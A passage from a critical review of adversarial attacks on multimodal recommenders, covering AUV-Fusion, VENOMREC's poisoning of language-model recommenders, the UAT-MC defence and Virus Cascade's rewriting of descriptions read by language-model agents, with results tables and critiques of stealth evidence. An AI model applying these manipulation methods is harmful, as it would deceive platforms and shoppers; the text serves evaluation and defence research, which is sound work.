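The attacks described so far change only the photo. A merchant who could also rewrite the product description, or who knew what users had bought, might succeed with a fainter change to the photo. A recent attack, AUV-Fusion, uses purchase histories to decide how to change the photo. Another, VENOMREC, alters images, texts and user histories together.

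### AUV-Fusion: a photo shaped by purchase histories

Ling and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the recommender nor the network that computes its image features. The attacker can see the histories of a tenth of the users and the photos of the items in those histories, and can replace the photos of the target items.

The attack uses these histories to compute a list of numbers that describes each user's taste. A small neural network turns these lists into a perturbation, multiplies it by a factor η and adds it to the photo's latent version inside a diffusion model. Like SC-DAG, AUV-Fusion works in latent space. No latent number can shift by more than η at this step, but Ling and colleagues do not report η's value and set no limit on how much any pixel can change.

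Instead, they subtract a penalty for distortion from the attacker's objective:

maximise (average HR@k) − λ × (average D)

D is the perceptual distortion between an altered photo and its original, and λ sets how much it counts. The objective penalizes distortion but doesn't cap it. If λ were 0.1 and D were 1 − SSIM, a gain of 0.02 in the hit rate would offset a drop in SSIM from 1 to 0.8. Training instead uses a weighted sum of three terms: the change in the photo's CLIP features, 1 − SSIM, and a term that rewards features matching users' tastes. The paper does not report the weights.

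The table shows HR@5 on Amazon men's clothing. The target items were the ten with the fewest interactions. INSA and EXPA used an epsilon of 32. SPAF is a 2024 attack that transfers the visual style of popular items.

| Recommender | EXPA | INSA | SPAF | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.00021 | 0.00117 | 0.00241 | 0.02047 |
| DVBPR | 0.00024 | 0.00028 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 |
| AMR | 0.00179 | 0.00372 | 0.00488 | 0.00946 |

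With VBPR, AUV-Fusion put an average target item in the top five of about 700 users, compared with about 80 for SPAF. With DVBPR, AUV-Fusion put it in the top five of only 37 users. The two attacks' results were much closer on Tradesy, where HR@20 for VBPR was 0.01368 with AUV-Fusion and 0.01371 with SPAF.

The table has no row for the original photos, so it is hard to tell how much the attack achieved. When Ling and colleagues set η to zero, so that the diffusion model redrew the photos without perturbation, HR@5 for VBPR was still 0.00818. That is 40% of the full attack's score and more than three times SPAF's. Either redrawing a photo promotes the item by itself, or these items already ranked fairly high.

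The attack also worked almost as well when the attacker knew only the purchases of another site's users. Trained on Tradesy's users, it reached an HR@5 of 0.01881 on Amazon, 92% of the result with Amazon's own users. Removing the term for users' tastes lowered HR@5 to 0.01084, so the term helps, but perhaps because it captures what makes fashion photos popular in general rather than individual users' tastes.

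The evidence for AUV-Fusion's stealth contains almost no numbers. Ling and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to pick the original from pairs of photos, and concluded that AUV-Fusion is harder to perceive than the other attacks. They present the scores in a chart and state no values in the text. The exact values matter because, if the answers were independent, 5,000 of them would be enough to distinguish a rate of 52% from guessing. Ling and colleagues also compare heatmaps, which show the parts of a photo that a network responds to, and find a clearer change with SPAF than with AUV-Fusion. This comparison doesn't measure what a person sees. They report neither the SSIM of the finished photos nor a test with a detector.

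The paper's formulas compute the perturbation from the users' data alone, without using the photo. If the code does the same, every photo in an attack receives the same latent pattern, which a detector could look for by testing a batch of photos together.

### VENOMREC: images, texts and histories in the training data

*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommenders built on multimodal language models, which process an item's text and image together. The main target, VIP5, generates a recommendation from a user's history and the text and images of the items in it.

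The attacker can't see the recommender's parameters but knows which public models it builds on, such as CLIP for images and T5 for text. The attacker also controls 0.1% of the users, about 39 accounts on the Amazon clothing dataset, and can change their histories, reviews and images. The platform then fine-tunes its recommender on data that includes these changes. By contrast, a merchant who replaces a photo after training needs no other accounts.

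The attack first averages the combined image and text features of best-selling items in the target item's category. It then moves the target item toward this average in repeated rounds:

- It finds the words and image patches that most affect how the model combines text and image.
- It changes the features of those patches.
- It replaces some of those words, rejecting replacements that fit the altered image much worse.

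Guan and colleagues limit the image change with an epsilon, but they apply it to the features of the patches, not to pixels, and do not state its value. The recommender also uses precomputed image features. An attacker on a real platform would still have to find a picture that produces the altered features, and that picture might look quite different from the original.

The table shows the exposure rate for rarely bought target items in what the paper calls the few-shot setting. The zero-shot results are similar.

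| Dataset | ER@5, VENOMREC | ER@20, VENOMREC | ER@20, INSA | ER@20, EXPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.1158 | 0.7170 | 0.0871 | 0.1252 |
| Sports | 0.0846 | 0.5837 | 0.1653 | 0.0880 |
| Toys | 0.4065 | 0.8674 | 0.2579 | 0.3200 |

Without an attack, the exposure rate was 0. These results apparently come from a single target item per dataset, since the clothing figures match those in a separate test with one target. With five targets, ER@20 on clothing fell to 0.1303 per item.

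Guan and colleagues report these measures of stealth:

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | FID | Image–text score, clean | Image–text score, attacked | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 94.95 | 90.91 | 92.09 | 42.89 | 0.0306 | 0.0033 | 0.0459 |
| Sports | 91.84 | 84.85 | 89.09 | 36.79 | 0.0178 | 0.0046 | 0.0841 |
| Toys | 94.95 | 90.91 | 92.09 | 43.20 | 0.0282 | 0.0061 | 0.0003 |

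ROUGE, which Guan and colleagues treat as a sign of fluency, measures only how much wording two texts share, in single words, word pairs or longer sequences. Identical texts score 100. Changing "cotton" to "leather" and "small" to "large" in a 40-word description leaves a ROUGE-1 of 95, though the text now describes a different product. All three scores are also identical for clothing and toys, which would be unlikely for two different sets of texts.

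FID does not measure whether people would notice a change in any one photo. It is also unclear what the FID scores compare here, because Guan and colleagues do not explain how they turned altered features into pictures or how many they used. They give no FID for the other attacks, so the scores do not support their claim that VENOMREC is stealthier than attacks on images or text alone.

The image–text score is even harder to interpret. The appendix defines it as the similarity between an item's image and text, which should stay stable. By that definition, the attack reduced the similarity by about 90% on clothing. The main text treats the score as a deviation, where lower is better, but then unaltered items should score 0.

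The direction score is meant to show that the image and text features move the same way. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. All three scores are close to 0, and the lowest is for toys, where the attack promoted the item most. The scores therefore give little support to the idea that the attack succeeds because the features move together.

Guan and colleagues report no test with viewers. They tried three defences, two that clean up text and one that filters suspicious user histories. ER@20 on clothing stayed at 0.6357 or higher under these defences, but none of them examined images.

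### Whether changing the text allows a fainter photo

AUV-Fusion cannot answer this question, because it uses the histories only as information and makes every change in the photo. VENOMREC could. Guan and colleagues added its parts one at a time on the clothing dataset:

| What the attacker changes | ER@5 | ER@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories | 0.0142 | 0.2669 |
| Histories and image | 0.0349 | 0.4173 |
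| Histories, image and text, separately | 0.0718 | 0.5617 |
| Histories, image and text, coordinated | 0.1158 | 0.7170 |

Adding text and coordination raised ER@20 from 0.4173 to 0.7170, so an attacker satisfied with 0.4173 could probably change the image less. Guan and colleagues did not lower epsilon to find out how much less. They also did not test histories and text with the original image, which would show whether the attack needs an altered image at all.

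With a larger language model and the toys dataset, VENOMREC only slightly outperformed a simple attack that just inserted the target item into users' histories, with an ER@20 of 0.9646 compared with 0.9543. The difference was larger in the top five, where VENOMREC reached 0.6578 and the simple attack 0.4992. Using more accounts can also make an attack more effective. On the clothing dataset, raising the share of controlled users from 0.1% to 0.7% increased ER@5 from 0.1158 to 0.8543. However, the attacker then needs about 276 accounts instead of 39, which creates more traces for a platform to find.

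Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) estimate the benefit of coordination more directly in *Band Together*. Their attacker knows the whole recommender and changes an item's image and text features, each by up to 10% of the length of its feature vector. They found that the users who most influence the image change are often not those who most influence the text change, so the two changes can pull the item in different directions. A coordinated version of the attack brings these directions closer together.

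Coordinating the two changes helped only slightly. On Amazon baby products with VBPR, a one-step attack raised the hit rate by 479% without coordination and 486% with it. Interpolating between Xian and colleagues' results for different sizes of change suggests that coordination would let the attacker reduce both changes from 10% to about 9.9% and get the same effect. The largest reduction in their one-step tests, for another recommender on clothing, would be to about 9.3%. These figures measure only the value of coordination, and Xian and colleagues did not test how much adding text to an image attack helps.

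Even if changing the text allowed a smaller epsilon, the listing as a whole could become more conspicuous. An epsilon of 4 keeps changes to the photo hard to see, but epsilon does not limit the description beside it, which could still contain false claims or clumsy sentences. A combined attack therefore needs a separate check on the wording and on any accounts it uses.

### UAT-MC: training against changes to image and text

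Xian and colleagues developed their attack to train a more robust recommender. Their defence, UAT-MC, extends AMR's adversarial training to cover text features as well as image features, and favours perturbations that shift both in a coordinated direction. It treats every item as a possible target because the platform can't know which one a merchant will promote.

The test of the defence used 100 items with five interactions each. The table shows the share of users whose top 50 includes the target item when the attacker uses coordinated PGD. MMGCN is a recommender that combines images and text through a graph of users and items, and UAT is the same defence without coordination.

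| Dataset and recommender | No defence, no attack | No defence, attacked | UAT, attacked | UAT-MC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 4.143% | 2.451% | 1.544% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.516% | 0.520% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.029% | 0.026% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.044% | 0.041% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.312% | 0.038% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.036% | 0.032% |

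Most of the protection comes from adversarial training itself. Coordination adds a lot in two of the six cases, both with VBPR. The defence also lowered Recall@10, which measures how often users get items they want, by 5% to 18% compared with the undefended recommenders.

Xian and colleagues trained and attacked with changes of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%. This table shows how much the one-step attack without coordination raised the hit rate for VBPR on clothing:

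| Training size | Attack 2.5% | Attack 5% | Attack 7.5% | Attack 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 121% | 519% | 1,508% | 3,558% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 328% | 1,004% | 2,487% |
| 5% | 34% | 100% | 245% | 522% |
| 7.5% | 13% | 36% | 67% | 124% |
| 10% | 3% | 9% | 17% | 27% |

Protection weakens but does not disappear when the attack is larger than the changes used in training. A recommender trained at 5% limited a 10% attack to a gain of 522%, about a seventh of the gain without a defence. The experiments include no attack above 10%, and for VBPR the gain was still rising at that level on all three datasets, even with the strongest training.

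A merchant who imitates a popular product's image features, as in EXPA, has no reason to stop at a 10% change. If the two products' feature vectors have equal length, a 10% change is enough for a full imitation only when their cosine similarity is already 0.995, meaning the features are almost identical. At a similarity of 0.8, a full imitation requires a 63% change. UAT-MC may therefore help against weak attacks but fail against a good imitation.

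As with AMR, these percentages cannot be converted to grey levels. Xian and colleagues call the changes imperceptible because they are small, but they did not alter any photos or texts that a person could inspect.

### Twenty people judging product descriptions

Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, did ask people. They attack recommenders in which language-model agents represent users, and sometimes items, and keep written notes about preferences. The attacker rewrites the target item's description and adds fake users, but changes no images. On a dataset of CDs and vinyl records, the item appeared in the top 20 for 37% to 55% of users, depending on the recommender.

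Twenty participants each read 120 descriptions in random order: 40 originals, 40 from the new attack, VirusCascade, and 40 from an earlier attack, DrunkAgent. They judged whether each description was manipulated and rated its factual consistency from 1 to 5.

| Descriptions | Flagged as manipulated | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 4.31 |
| VirusCascade | 21.9% | 4.16 |
| DrunkAgent | 28.7% | 4.02 |

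Participants flagged genuine texts almost as often as VirusCascade's, but the study doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable. With 800 judgements of each kind, the difference of 2.6 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and probably more because each person gave many answers. Hao and colleagues report no significant difference in factual consistency between the originals and VirusCascade's texts (p = 0.25), but a test with 20 people could easily miss a small difference. The paper also doesn't explain what participants compared the descriptions with when rating factual consistency.

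The automatic scores don't match the readers' judgments. VirusCascade's texts have a ROUGE-1 of 0.321 on a scale of 0 to 1, so they share about a third of their wording with the originals. By this measure, VirusCascade changes the text far more than VENOMREC does, yet readers rarely objected. Hao and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. VirusCascade scored 32.22, close to the average of 28.78 for original descriptions. DrunkAgent scored 49.93, still within the originals' range of 10.31 to 90.02, although people flagged its texts more often. A filter that rejected only texts outside that range would have let both attacks through.

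These findings concern text only. A reader can accept a completely rewritten description because there are many normal ways to describe a record, but noise on an image's white background is harder to accept as normal.

A similar study of images could show altered and original photos one at a time, as Fazlija and colleagues did. It would have to control for things that matter little for text, such as photo size, screen, viewing distance and whether people can zoom in. Each participant should see only one version of a product, because seeing others would reveal the change. The study would also need more answers, with about 1,100 independent judgements each for altered and original photos to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flagged photos from 19% to 24%.

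A study of combined attacks should show participants the whole listing. Some listings would have only an altered photo, some only altered text, and some a weaker change to both, with the changes adjusted to promote the item equally in all three groups. Comparing how often participants flag listings in each group, and how often they flag unaltered ones, would show whether splitting the change between photo and text makes it harder to notice.
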